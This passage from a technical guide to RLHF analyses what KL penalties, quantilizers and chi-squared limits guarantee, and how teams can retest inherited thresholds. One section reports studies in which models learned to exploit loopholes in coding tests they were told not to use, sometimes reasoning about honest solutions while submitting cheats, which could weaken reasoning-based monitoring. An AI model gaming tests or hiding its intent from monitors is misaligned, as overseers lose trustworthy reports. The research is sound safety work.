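A KL budget does give one firm guarantee. Take any behaviour that a response either shows or does not show, such as giving dangerous medical advice. Let $q$ be the share of responses that show it under the reference policy, and $p$ the share under the trained policy. Sorting responses into two groups discards information, so the divergence between the two-group distributions can't exceed the divergence between the full ones:

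$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\ge\; p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Setting the right side equal to the budget and solving for $p$ gives the highest rate the budget allows. If the reference model shows the behaviour once in a million responses and the budget is 6 nats, $p$ is 0.484. The two terms are then 6.34 and −0.34 nats.

| Rate under the reference | 0.1 nats | 1 nat | 6 nats | 10 nats |
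|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.7% | 22% | 91% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 48% | 76% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.7% | 5.9% | 32% | 52% |

A policy can reach these rates by making every response that shows the behaviour more likely by one factor and every other response less likely by another, so the KL figure alone cannot guarantee a lower rate. Limiting a one-in-a-million behaviour to at most one response in a thousand would require a KL budget of about 0.006 nats per response, a thousandth of TRL's old default.

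Training moves towards these limits only if the reward favours the behaviour. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes the best policy under the penalised objective as a Bayesian posterior. The reference policy is the prior and the reward acts as evidence, so a large enough reward can overcome any prior above zero. At a KL coefficient of 0.05, earning 0.69 points more than the alternatives multiplies a behaviour's odds by $e^{13.8}$, or about a million, which raises them from one in a million to even.

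Limited sampling gives real runs some protection besides the KL term. The reward can reinforce a behaviour only after the policy produces it, and a one-in-a-million behaviour would appear about twice in a run of two million responses. This protection is weaker when the policy can reach the rare behaviour by small steps from a more common one.

Averaging over prompts loosens the guarantee further. An average of 6 nats allows 600 nats on 1 per cent of prompts if the policy matches the reference on the rest. On those prompts, any behaviour with a reference probability above about $10^{-260}$ could become certain. If the 1 per cent are requests about weapons or self-harm, the average provides almost no assurance about the responses that matter most.

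Rare behaviours also barely affect the measured KL. Raising a behaviour's frequency from one response in a trillion to one in 10,000 requires a KL of only 0.0017 nats, far too little to notice on a dashboard.

### Quantilizers and a limit on every response

A stricter kind of limit applies to each response separately. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it for software agents and called it quantilization. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer takes a trusted distribution of actions, such as those people would probably take, ranks them by expected utility, and picks one at random from the top few per cent.

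If it picks from the top fraction $f$, no action becomes more than $1/f$ times as likely as before. Suppose every action has some hidden cost $c(a)$ that is never negative. Then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{f}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

where $D$ is the trusted distribution and $Q$ is the quantilizer's. Picking from the top 10 per cent can cost at most ten times as much as the trusted distribution on average, and picking from the top 1 per cent at most a hundred times as much. The designer need not know what the cost is. Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that keep the cost this low.

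A KL limit of 6 nats allows a one-in-a-million behaviour to rise to 48 per cent of responses. KL limits the average log-ratio between the new policy and the original, so a policy can stay within the limit while making one kind of response far more likely. Some sampling methods have a tighter cap at the same KL. Picking from the top 1 in 400 responses also uses 6 nats, but it can make the behaviour at most 400 times as common, which is 0.04 per cent of responses. Best-of-$n$ sampling makes no response more than $n$ times as likely, so the best of 1,100 responses, also at 6 nats, could show the behaviour at most 0.11 per cent of the time.

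The guarantee depends on how often the trusted distribution leads to disaster. If people cause a disaster once in a million attempts, multiplying that risk by 400 may already be too much. Repeated use also weakens the guarantee. If an agent picks separately from the top 10 per cent of its options at each of six steps, a harmful plan that needs six unusual steps can become a million times as likely.

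*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) considers proxy rewards that can also undervalue actions. The guarantee still holds if there is a known limit on how much the proxy undervalues them. Without that limit, only imitating the trusted distribution has a guarantee, because a quantilizer might discard the actions whose value the proxy misses.

Carey's experiments in three simulated tasks only partly matched the theory. Quantilizers trained on human demonstrations beat agents that maximised the proxy in all three. They clearly beat plain imitation only on a hopping robot task, where the quantilizer kept the top 1 per cent of demonstrations. They did somewhat worse than imitation on car driving and video pinball, although pinball was the one task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The networks only approximated a quantilizer, which may explain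 the mismatch with the theory.

### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

Even with a tiny KL budget, proxy reward can grow without limit if the reward model's errors are extreme enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for heavy-tailed rewards. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows, as with stock market returns.

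The proof constructs a policy that almost always behaves like the reference but occasionally gives a response with an enormous score. Suppose a reward exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ under the reference. Scores above a million then occur once in $10^{18}$ responses. Raising their frequency to one in 10,000 costs

$$10^{-4}\,\ln\frac{10^{-4}}{10^{-18}} - 10^{-4} \approx 0.003 \text{ nats}$$

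and raises the average reward by 150, since scores in this tail average 1.5 million. With a higher cut-off, the same gain costs even less. A normal distribution behaves quite differently. Scores above 10 standard deviations are so rare that raising their frequency to one in ten costs 5 nats, for an average gain of only one standard deviation.

If the huge scores come from errors and true quality is light-tailed, the policy's average true quality stays close to the reference's even as the proxy reward rises sharply. The "catastrophe" in the theorem is this lack of real improvement. The theorem does not show that the model becomes worse than the reference, although a rare response chosen for an enormous error could be harmful in ways that the average hides.

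If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true quality, as in the earlier case of normally distributed noise, lowering the KL coefficient $\lambda$ raises quality without limit, provided that quality itself has no upper bound. The best policy weights each response by $e^{r/\lambda}$. When the reward $r$ is quality $V$ plus error $X$, this weight is the product of $e^{V/\lambda}$ and $e^{X/\lambda}$, so it favors higher quality regardless of the error.

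That reassuring result can fail when the reward model's errors are not independent of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality follows a standard normal distribution and the reward model errs only on mediocre answers, those within one standard deviation of the average. The errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2 and average zero at every level of quality. The highest scores then come almost entirely from mediocre answers, and selecting for extreme scores does not improve quality.

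To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with two open reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They also used the larger model to score 16,000 responses written by a chat model. The scores on written responses looked roughly normally distributed, but the evidence for the larger model on random tokens was ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but Gao and colleagues' gold rewards still fell under optimisation. Kwa and colleagues' preferred explanation for the fall is that errors and quality are not independent.

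They also argue, without a proof, that keeping KL near a fixed target, as the old adaptive controller does, would probably produce almost no gain in true quality when errors are heavy-tailed. A bounded reward removes the problem they do prove, because a score that can't exceed 1 has no extreme tail. But bounding can create a new error. For example, a trading agent trained on clipped profits has no incentive to keep a loss from growing past the clipping limit.

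*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment* (2024) addresses intermediate cases between these, giving upper limits on the reward gain from a given KL when the reward's tails are somewhat heavier than a normal distribution's. Before relying on any such limit, a team would have to check the tail of its own reward model's scores, but a few thousand samples provide little evidence about events that occur once in a billion.

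### A reference policy that only imitates trusted behaviour

All of these bounds measure distance from the reference policy, which is only a model of the behaviour people trust. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that a policy can stay close to the model and still be infinitely far from that behaviour. Suppose a person never takes a certain action, and a model of that person takes it 1 per cent of the time. KL(person‖model) is then about 0.01 nats. If a policy is identical to the model, KL(policy‖model) is zero, but KL(policy‖person) is infinite.

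Their main theorem explains why an imitator would leave such openings. It concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of the behaviour it has seen and gives more weight to shorter programs. When something unprecedented happens, the data can't rule out the explanation "behave as before until this event, then maximise reward". If that explanation takes $\Delta$ more bits to describe than the ordinary one, the imitator still gives it a probability of at least $2^{-\Delta}$. A policy can therefore switch to maximising reward while adding at most $\Delta$ bits, or $0.69\Delta$ nats, of KL divergence from the imitator.

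More training data hardly helps, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The theorem's bound is loose by RLHF standards. The extra description must include a planner and the reward function, and even a compact program of 1,000 bits would put the ceiling at about 690 nats. The theorem therefore does not show that a 6-nat budget for a single response fails. But the bound applies to drift over the agent's whole lifetime, and an agent allowed 6 nats per response could reach that ceiling after 115 responses. The threat is greatest for an agent that can plan across responses.

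Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. One copy, trained with PPO, played a teacher, and the original model played a student. The teacher's reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies. A fixed penalty per token had proved hard to tune because the teacher either ignored it or never learned. The researchers therefore built a policy that could not exceed a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole 256-token conversation.

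With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. A silent student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward, and empty turns leave room for many such rewards. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns. After that, the base model also assigned high probability to further silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher fell silent less consistently. GPT-3.5 judged the untrained model's teaching better in 85 per cent of comparisons with the 10-nat policies and 89 per cent with the 20-nat ones.

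Lengthening the conversation while keeping the total KL budget fixed left empty turns about as frequent at 10 nats and made them more frequent at 20, even though KL per token fell. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise practitioners to think in terms of total KL.

The experiment used one artificial task and a crude reward, and the failure it produced, a silent teacher, was mild. It supports the idea that a policy can diverge from the reference model once to enter a simple pattern, then follow that pattern with little further divergence. It does not test the claim that maximising reward is a simple pattern, because silence is simple whether or not it maximises reward.

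One proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns. If three models give an action probabilities of 10 per cent, 1 per cent and zero, the imitator gives it zero. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. As long as the true model is in the set, a KL limit measured from this imitator is at least as strict as the same limit measured from the person. Nobody yet has a practical way to compute such an imitator for a language model.

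### Replacing KL with chi-squared divergence

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, keep an ordinary reference policy and change the divergence. They assume only that proxy and true reward have a correlation $r$ above zero on the reference policy's own behaviour. After both rewards have been scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the proxy is $r$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times an uncorrelated error. The policy can raise the average error by at most the square root of the chi-squared divergence, so

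$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big), \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right] - 1$$

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1.5 and a chi-squared divergence of 4, the true reward must rise by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If the proxy gain were 1.2, the bound would not guarantee any increase.

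Chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio itself, while KL averages its logarithm, so extreme ratios raise chi-squared far more. The heavy-tailed example above has a KL of 0.003 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about ten billion. Picking from the top 1 in 400 responses gives a chi-squared divergence of 399. Under a limit of 399, a one-in-a-million behaviour could rise to 2 per cent of responses, compared with 48 per cent under a limit of 6 nats of KL.

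Laidlaw and colleagues also argue for comparing the situations a policy reaches, not just the actions it chooses. In their insulin-dosing simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked close to the reference but left patients with glucose far outside the healthy range. They trained policies in five environments with five seeds each and report the median true reward at the best penalty weight.

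| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, situations and actions | Chi-squared, situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
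| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |

Most of the improvement on insulin came from including the situations reached in the comparison. Switching from KL to chi-squared made a large difference only in the small tomato-watering grid. In RLHF, where a single response makes the comparisons with and without situations equivalent, chi-squared led KL by 0.13, while the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27 between seeds. That lead is weak evidence for replacing KL in ordinary chat training.

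Agents that take many steps are a stronger case, although part of the problem there comes from using a per-step average. The two-group argument also applies to whole attempts, so a limit on total KL does restrict the situations an agent can reach.

The chi-squared bound is closer to an engineering margin than a KL budget is, because its conditions are explicit. A team could estimate the correlation from human ratings of the reference policy's answers. The divergence is harder to measure, since rare responses with very large probability ratios can dominate the average, and a sample may contain none of them. Huang, Zhan and colleagues also favour chi-squared, for preference training on a fixed dataset, but their case is mainly theoretical.

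### What KL limits do well

The RLHF row of that table is also good evidence that the ordinary KL penalty helps. The true reward fell from 16.4 to 9.2 without the penalty and rose to 16.8 with it.

A KL limit works well against degenerate text, because nonsense contains many unlikely tokens and their log-ratios add up. Kwa and colleagues searched for token strings that the 7-billion-parameter reward model would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses, but its log-probability under the chat model was −1,340. Using it in 1 per cent of responses would add 13 nats of KL and raise the average reward by only 0.02 points. A 6-nat limit would keep it below half a per cent of responses, a much stronger guarantee than the limit gives against a fluent one-in-a-million answer.

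KL also compares well with some alternatives. A total variation limit of 0.05 would let a policy move 5 per cent of its probability to actions the reference never takes, while any finite KL budget prevents the policy from taking those actions at all. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, only actions that maximise the flawed reward become more likely, even if the reference is perfectly trustworthy.

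A KL limit keeps the policy near the reward model's training data only if the reference policy resembles the source of that data. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* analyses RLHF for users with differing preferences and traces its most severe losses to a mismatch between the reference policy and that source. A team that trains its reward model on another model's answers may therefore get less protection from the same KL limit. The *RL's Razor* experiments support keeping drift low to preserve old skills.

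### Tests against emergent misalignment

A harder test is whether a KL penalty can stop a model from becoming broadly harmful. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.1 to supervised fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant. They trained it on four sets of subtly harmful answers and measured KL on the training examples. They then used a language model to judge the assistant's answers to general questions and to new questions from the same field as the training data. The table gives the percentage of answers judged harmful.

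| Training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, KL penalty | Same field, no penalty | Same field, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

The penalty removed at least 90 per cent of the harmful answers to general questions on every dataset, though each figure comes from a single run. The original assistant gave harmful answers only 0.08 per cent of the time, so the penalised models still gave them between 5 and 28 times as often.

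The penalty sometimes blocked harmless learning as well. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38 per cent accuracy on algebra problems in which operators had swapped meanings, while the penalised model stayed at or near zero. But the penalty slightly improved the score on questions in Faroese, which the model also had to learn almost from scratch. In a GRPO run on school mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model, a coefficient of 0.1 lowered accuracy from 90.7 to 87.7 per cent.

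KL measures the size of a change, whether the change is harmful or useful, so a method aimed at the harm itself should do better. Kaczér and colleagues got their best overall results by mixing in 5 per cent of ordinary training examples, chosen because misaligned models assigned them much lower probability than the aligned model did. This cut emergent misalignment by 94 per cent on average, and the model could still learn the swapped operators. They also cite 2026 work by Soligo and colleagues in which misalignment spread again after a little further training without the penalty, so a team that later fine-tunes a protected model can't assume that the protection will last.

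Emergent misalignment can also start in reinforcement learning when a model learns to cheat on its tasks, as Anthropic showed in 2025 on its own coding environments. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, varied safety training, and inoculation prompting, which changes the training prompt so that the model does not learn the behaviour as a general trait. The list does not include a KL penalty, but Anthropic may not have tried one.

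The UK AI Security Institute varied the KL penalty in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). It trained four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters on programming problems whose tests had deliberate loopholes. The prompt described the loopholes and told the models not to use them. Every model learned to cheat with most of the three KL coefficients tested (0, 0.005 and 0.02). Passing the tests earned 4 points, so at face value a penalty with a coefficient of 0.02 would cancel the reward only after 200 nats of drift.

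The wider misalignment that followed did not vary consistently with the penalty. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the overall rate was 4.0 per cent without a penalty and 4.3 per cent with a penalty of 0.02. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the higher penalty came with less misalignment, but also with more cases in which the model worked on an honest solution in its written reasoning and then submitted a program that cheated. Golechha and colleagues suspect the two effects are connected.

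Openly planning to cheat may take many tokens that are unlikely under the reference model, while the cheat itself may take only a few. The KL penalty would then fall mostly on the stated plan, so raising the KL coefficient could make cheating harder to catch for a team that monitors its models by reading their reasoning.

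## Testing an inherited threshold on a new training run

A team can find out how much room an inherited threshold leaves by loosening it on the new model until a problem appears. For example, a fictional team trains an 8-billion-parameter chat model with DPO and then with PPO against a learned reward model. Its configuration, taken from an older model with a different tokenizer, sets a target KL of 6, a clip range of 0.2 and a DPO beta of 0.1. These settings and the results below are illustrative.

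### Recording and converting the three values

The team first writes down what each number limits, its unit and its source.

| Setting | What it limits | Unit | Source | Effect of the new tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target KL of 6 | Drift from the reference policy over the run | Nats, summed over a response | TRL default, probably from 24-token continuations | Almost none on the total |
| Clip range of 0.2 | Reward for changing a token's probability in one update | Ratio per token | Simulated robots | Tighter for some words, if tokens are longer |
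| DPO beta of 0.1 | Nothing directly; it scales the log-ratios | Multiplies nats summed over an answer | A default that its authors barely tuned | Almost none |

Suppose the new tokenizer needs 200 tokens for answers that used to take 250. The target stays at 6 nats per response, but the same drift is now 0.030 nats per token instead of 0.024. The new reward model's scores also vary twice as much among answers to one prompt, so the team doubles the starting KL coefficient from 0.2 to 0.4. The clip range has no exact conversion, so the team leaves it unchanged for the trials.

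### Trials on both sides of each value

The team does one run with a low, fixed coefficient and saves a checkpoint each time the measured drift passes a chosen level. Four short runs with targets of 3, 6, 12 and 24 nats might never reach those amounts of drift, because the adaptive controller changes the coefficient slowly. The single run relies on Gao, Schulman and Hilton's tentative finding that a penalty does not change the gold reward at a given KL, so the team later confirms its choice with the penalty it plans to use.

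At each checkpoint, people compare the policy's answers with the reference policy's on 500 prompts that neither the policy nor the reward model has trained on. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. The team also averages the log-ratio over 16 responses to each prompt to measure drift on that prompt. Before looking at any results, the team decides to count as a break either a win rate five points below the peak or the same fault appearing across one kind of prompt.

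| Mean drift (illustrative) | Gain in proxy reward | Win rate | Prompts above 50 nats | Mean length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nats | 0.9 | 57% | 0 | 205 |
| 6 nats | 1.2 | 61% | 2 | 215 |
| 12 nats | 1.7 | 63% | 10 | 240 |
| 18 nats | 2.1 | 61% | 21 | 270 |
| 24 nats | 2.4 | 55% | 40 | 310 |

Average quality drops somewhere between 18 and 24 nats of mean drift, but the ten high-drift prompts at 12 nats already show a problem. All ten ask about medical symptoms, and the policy answers each with nearly the same reassuring paragraph. These prompts drift about 60 nats each but add only 1.2 nats to the mean, so the mean alone would not have revealed the problem. The two high-drift prompts at 6 nats show no such fault. The team keeps its target of 6 nats and records that the fault on medical questions first appeared at twice that drift, and the drop in average quality at four times.

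The team tries clip ranges of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 with its planned two passes over each batch. Win rates differ by less than two points. Raising the number of passes to eight pushes the clip fraction from 1 to 15 per cent, and the reward collapses. The team therefore keeps 0.2 and focuses on limiting the number of passes.

When a loss is new to a team, the first trials should cover a wider range of values. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that GSPO's published clip range, on the order of 0.0001, worked poorly on an 8-billion-parameter model. A range about ten times as wide worked better, and small changes around it made little difference. Trials at half and double the published value would not have reached that better range.

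### What the failures look like in the logs

| In the logs | Likely cause | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward rises while held-out quality falls | The policy is exploiting the reward model | Plot each part of the reward separately and read the highest-scoring answers |
| The clip fraction jumps | Sampler and trainer disagree, samples are stale, or there are too many passes | Compare the two programs' token probabilities under the same weights |
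| KL spikes on a few prompts while the mean stays steady | One kind of prompt has an easily exploited reward | Read answers to the 1 per cent of prompts with the most drift |
| Answers grow longer but are no better at equal length | The reward favours length, or the policy has no reason to stop | Count the responses that reach the maximum length |

The opening pages of Verma contain a similar chart, with a useful entry for evaluation scores that can no longer be reproduced. The entry starts with the number of test questions, the decoding settings and the code that extracts answers, all of which can change a score even when the model stays the same.

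The share of responses cut off at the maximum length can give early warning of a collapse. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, training on batches of 768 responses typically became unstable once 10 to 15 per cent of responses were cut off, and did not recover without intervention. In their stable 8-billion-parameter runs, the share stayed below 5 per cent for most of training.

*GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) recommends logging the "completion clipped ratio", which is the share of responses that are cut off. Despite its name, it is unrelated to PPO's clip range. The paper also tracks how much rewards vary relative to their mean. When rewards hardly vary, GRPO has little to learn from, and the paper suggests sampling at a higher temperature to get more varied responses.

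### How many runs it takes to tell two settings apart

For DPO, the team tries four betas (0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3) at three learning rates each. It ranks the twelve runs after 30 per cent of training and finishes the best three. Ranking runs that early worked fairly well in the Qwen3 experiments by Mahadik and colleagues. A beta of 0.03 beats 0.1 by four points. With only one run of each, the gap could easily be luck, because a different random seed changes the data order and sometimes the outcome.

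Sweeps of the KL coefficient have the same problem. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO with a new algorithm, KLQ, across a range of KL coefficients, using 1-billion-parameter Pythia policies on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogue data. For the exact solution of the penalised objective, a lower coefficient always means more drift and at least as much reward, so reward should rise steadily with drift across such a sweep. The measured curves went up and down instead. Brown, Wells and colleagues attributed most of the differences to training noise, and they lacked the computing power for many repeats.

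Any team can use this check without extra runs. If proxy reward drops from one coefficient to the next where it should have risen, the size of the drop gives a rough idea of the noise, provided both runs have trained long enough.

Brown and colleagues also had a language model compare the two algorithms' answers at each coefficient, but on only 32 prompts per dataset. The standard error of each win rate is therefore up to 9 points, which is too large to rank the coefficients. Most of their other settings were TRL defaults, including the learning rate of 0.0000141, which dates from 2019. They tested this rate, and it was a good choice for both algorithms on both datasets.

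The number of runs needed follows from a standard formula. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each setting needs about

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{s}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs, where $s$ is the standard deviation between seeds. When the answer is below about ten, one or two more runs are needed, because so few runs give a poor estimate of $s$. For a 90 per cent chance, the 16 becomes 21.

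Published estimates of $s$ differ widely. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write programs, *QLPO* (2026) trained models on mathematics, and *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a model to reason in a language with little training data. Each paper used three seeds.

| Training | Standard deviation between seeds (points) | Runs per setting to detect 1 point |
|---|---|---|
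| Programming, 32B | Up to 0.5 | 4 |
| Programming, 7B | 0.7 to 1.0 | 8 to 16 |
| Mathematics with GRPO, 7B | 0.5 | 4 |
| Low-resource language, 35B | 4.4 | About 300 |

In the last case, two runs scored about 76 and the third 68.7, which looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary scatter. Three runs are also too few to estimate the noise precisely. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* gives a 95 per cent interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for its own standard deviation of 4.4, and by the same calculation a measured standard deviation of 0.5 could have a true value of 3. None of these projects varied a KL coefficient or used a reward model trained on human preferences, so a team has to measure the noise in its own runs. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the formula gives 16 runs per setting to detect a 5-point difference and 44 to detect a 3-point difference.

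Response length is noisier still. For GRPO, *QLPO* reports a mean length of 9,256 tokens and a standard deviation between seeds of 1,076 tokens, or 12 per cent of the mean. Detecting a 10 per cent change in length would take about 22 runs per setting, so a single run may exceed a 10 per cent limit on length change by chance.

Suppose the fictional team's DPO scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. Detecting a 4-point difference then takes five or six runs per setting. The team runs each setting six more times and excludes the original pair of runs, because luck probably inflated the best score among the twelve candidates. Suppose the new runs shrink the 0.03 setting's lead over 0.1 to 1 point, with a standard error of 1.2. The team keeps 0.1, knowing that it could still be about three points worse.

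Real DPO runs can be noisier than this. Çağatan and Akgün tried to add Anthropic's dialogue data to their experiments but dropped it because DPO's results varied a lot between runs and didn't beat the supervised model.

### How far a short run predicts a long one

Repeating full-length runs is expensive, so teams would like to decide from shorter ones. Khatri and colleagues tested this over more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly by training an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with verifiable rewards. They fitted the pass rate on held-out problems with an S-shaped curve:

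$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the computing time, $R_0$ the starting pass rate, $A$ the ceiling that the run approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the computing time at which the run has made half of its total gain, and $B$ the steepness of the curve. With the researchers' recommended recipe, ScaleRL, a curve fitted to the first 8,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the next 8,000. In their longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours predicted the result at 100,000. Three repeats of a shorter run gave ceilings within 0.015 of a central value, so the researchers ignore differences in $A$ below 0.02.

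The beginning of a run is a poor guide to the rest, and most of the study's fitted curves leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours. Settings that look best early can also lose later. With responses of up to about 14,000 tokens, performance had a ceiling of 0.610 and reached half its total gain by 2,542 GPU-hours. Allowing 32,000 tokens raised the ceiling to 0.645 but delayed the halfway point to 11,272 GPU-hours. According to the fitted curves, the first setting has made 70 per cent of its total gain after 4,000 GPU-hours and the second only 12 per cent, so a trial that stopped there would probably have picked the setting with the lower ceiling.

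Two clip ranges that look equal in a short trial may perform differently by the end of a longer run. Using DAPO's loss, Khatri and colleagues found that as the upper clip limit was raised, the level at which performance plateaued rose and then fell. Many other settings changed only how fast the run reached its plateau.

A fitted curve can't predict a collapse. In the ScaleRL experiments, a GRPO comparison run became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours as more responses were cut off. An S-shaped curve also never turns down, so one fitted to gold reward before its peak would predict further gains where overoptimisation was about to begin. The ScaleRL experiments used no learned reward model or KL penalty, so they offer no direct support for extrapolating a KL budget.

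Newer work suggests extrapolating only modestly. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted the S-shaped curve and a simpler one in which scores rise with the logarithm of compute, and both matched the observed data almost perfectly. Predictions were reliable up to twice the observed compute in mathematics, but less so in programming and planning, where training was noisier. Half the planned length is therefore a sensible minimum for a trial to choose between close settings.

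### Why the trials should use the target model

Predicting a larger model's results from a smaller one's is a different problem, and Khatri and colleagues leave finding laws for it to future work. Their recipe did carry over from the 8-billion-parameter model to Llama 4 Scout, a much larger mixture-of-experts model, but some details did not. When GSPO runs diverged, restarting from an earlier checkpoint worked on the smaller model but not on Scout. Computing the final layer at higher precision made little difference to ScaleRL on the smaller model but helped on Scout.

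Stability does not necessarily change steadily with model size. In Çağatan and Akgün's entropy-bonus runs at a low learning rate, training was stable for the models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters but not for the one with 2.8 billion. They ran only one seed per setting, so this could be chance. With the ordinary penalty, the largest model trained well while using little KL, and they conclude that effective KL budgets vary with model size.

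Pretraining has a well-known method for copying settings from small models to large ones. In an ordinary network, each unit adds up signals from every unit in the layer before. After a training step, the changes in those signals tend to reinforce each other, so their sum grows with the network's width, and a learning rate that suits a narrow model changes a wide one too much. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) corrects for this with the maximal update parametrisation, which scales the initial weights and each layer's learning rate according to width. A team can then tune a small model and copy its settings to a larger one, a process known as muTransfer. Using settings tuned on a 40-million-parameter model, a 6.7-billion-parameter model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size. The tuning took 7 per cent as much compute as pretraining.

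The muTransfer method gives little help with RLHF thresholds. It covers learning rates and similar optimiser settings but excludes regularisation, because the right amount depends on the data as well as the model. A KL coefficient or DPO beta limits how closely the policy follows a reward or a set of labels, so it acts more like regularisation than like a learning rate. *Tensor Programs V* also warns that muTransfer may not be enough for fine-tuning on small datasets, and may fail across different data or tasks. Even for pretraining, *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) found that the method's assumptions hold only briefly at the start. After that, weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, stabilises training.

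Learning rates can transfer after pretraining too. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 and Llama models on four customer datasets. With LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, the best learning rate was 0.001 for models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. When they trained all the weights, the best rate differed by a factor of about two between datasets.

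The margin between the best learning rate and an unstable one did not transfer as well across model sizes. LoRA runs became unstable only at a learning rate of 0.003, and mostly on the larger models. At that rate, Llama 3.1 8B failed to improve on its starting point in 16 runs. Someone who had tuned only the smallest models could have safely used the same best learning rate on the larger ones, but would have overestimated how far they could raise it before training became unstable.

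*Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) describes a LoRA set-up whose best learning rate also works for training all the weights. Its tests included reinforcement learning. Using this set-up could reduce the compute needed to search for a learning rate. Neither project tested KL coefficients, clip ranges or DPO betas, so these should still be tested on the target model.

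### When to test again

The team records each limit in a table with its unit, the drift or number of passes at which something broke, and the test conditions. When one of those conditions changes, the team can use the table to see which tests to repeat.

| Change | Target KL | Clip range | DPO beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| New preference data | Retest once the reward model has trained on it | Keep | Retest together with the learning rate |
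| New reward model | Retest | Keep, but watch the clip fraction | Not affected |
| Larger policy | Check held-out quality earlier in the run | Retest the number of passes | Retest together with the learning rate |
| Much longer answers | Retest, with drift plotted by token position | Retest if the loss uses one ratio per response | Retest |
| New training or generation software | Check the unit and the KL estimator | Compare sampler and trainer probabilities | Check whether the loss divides by length |

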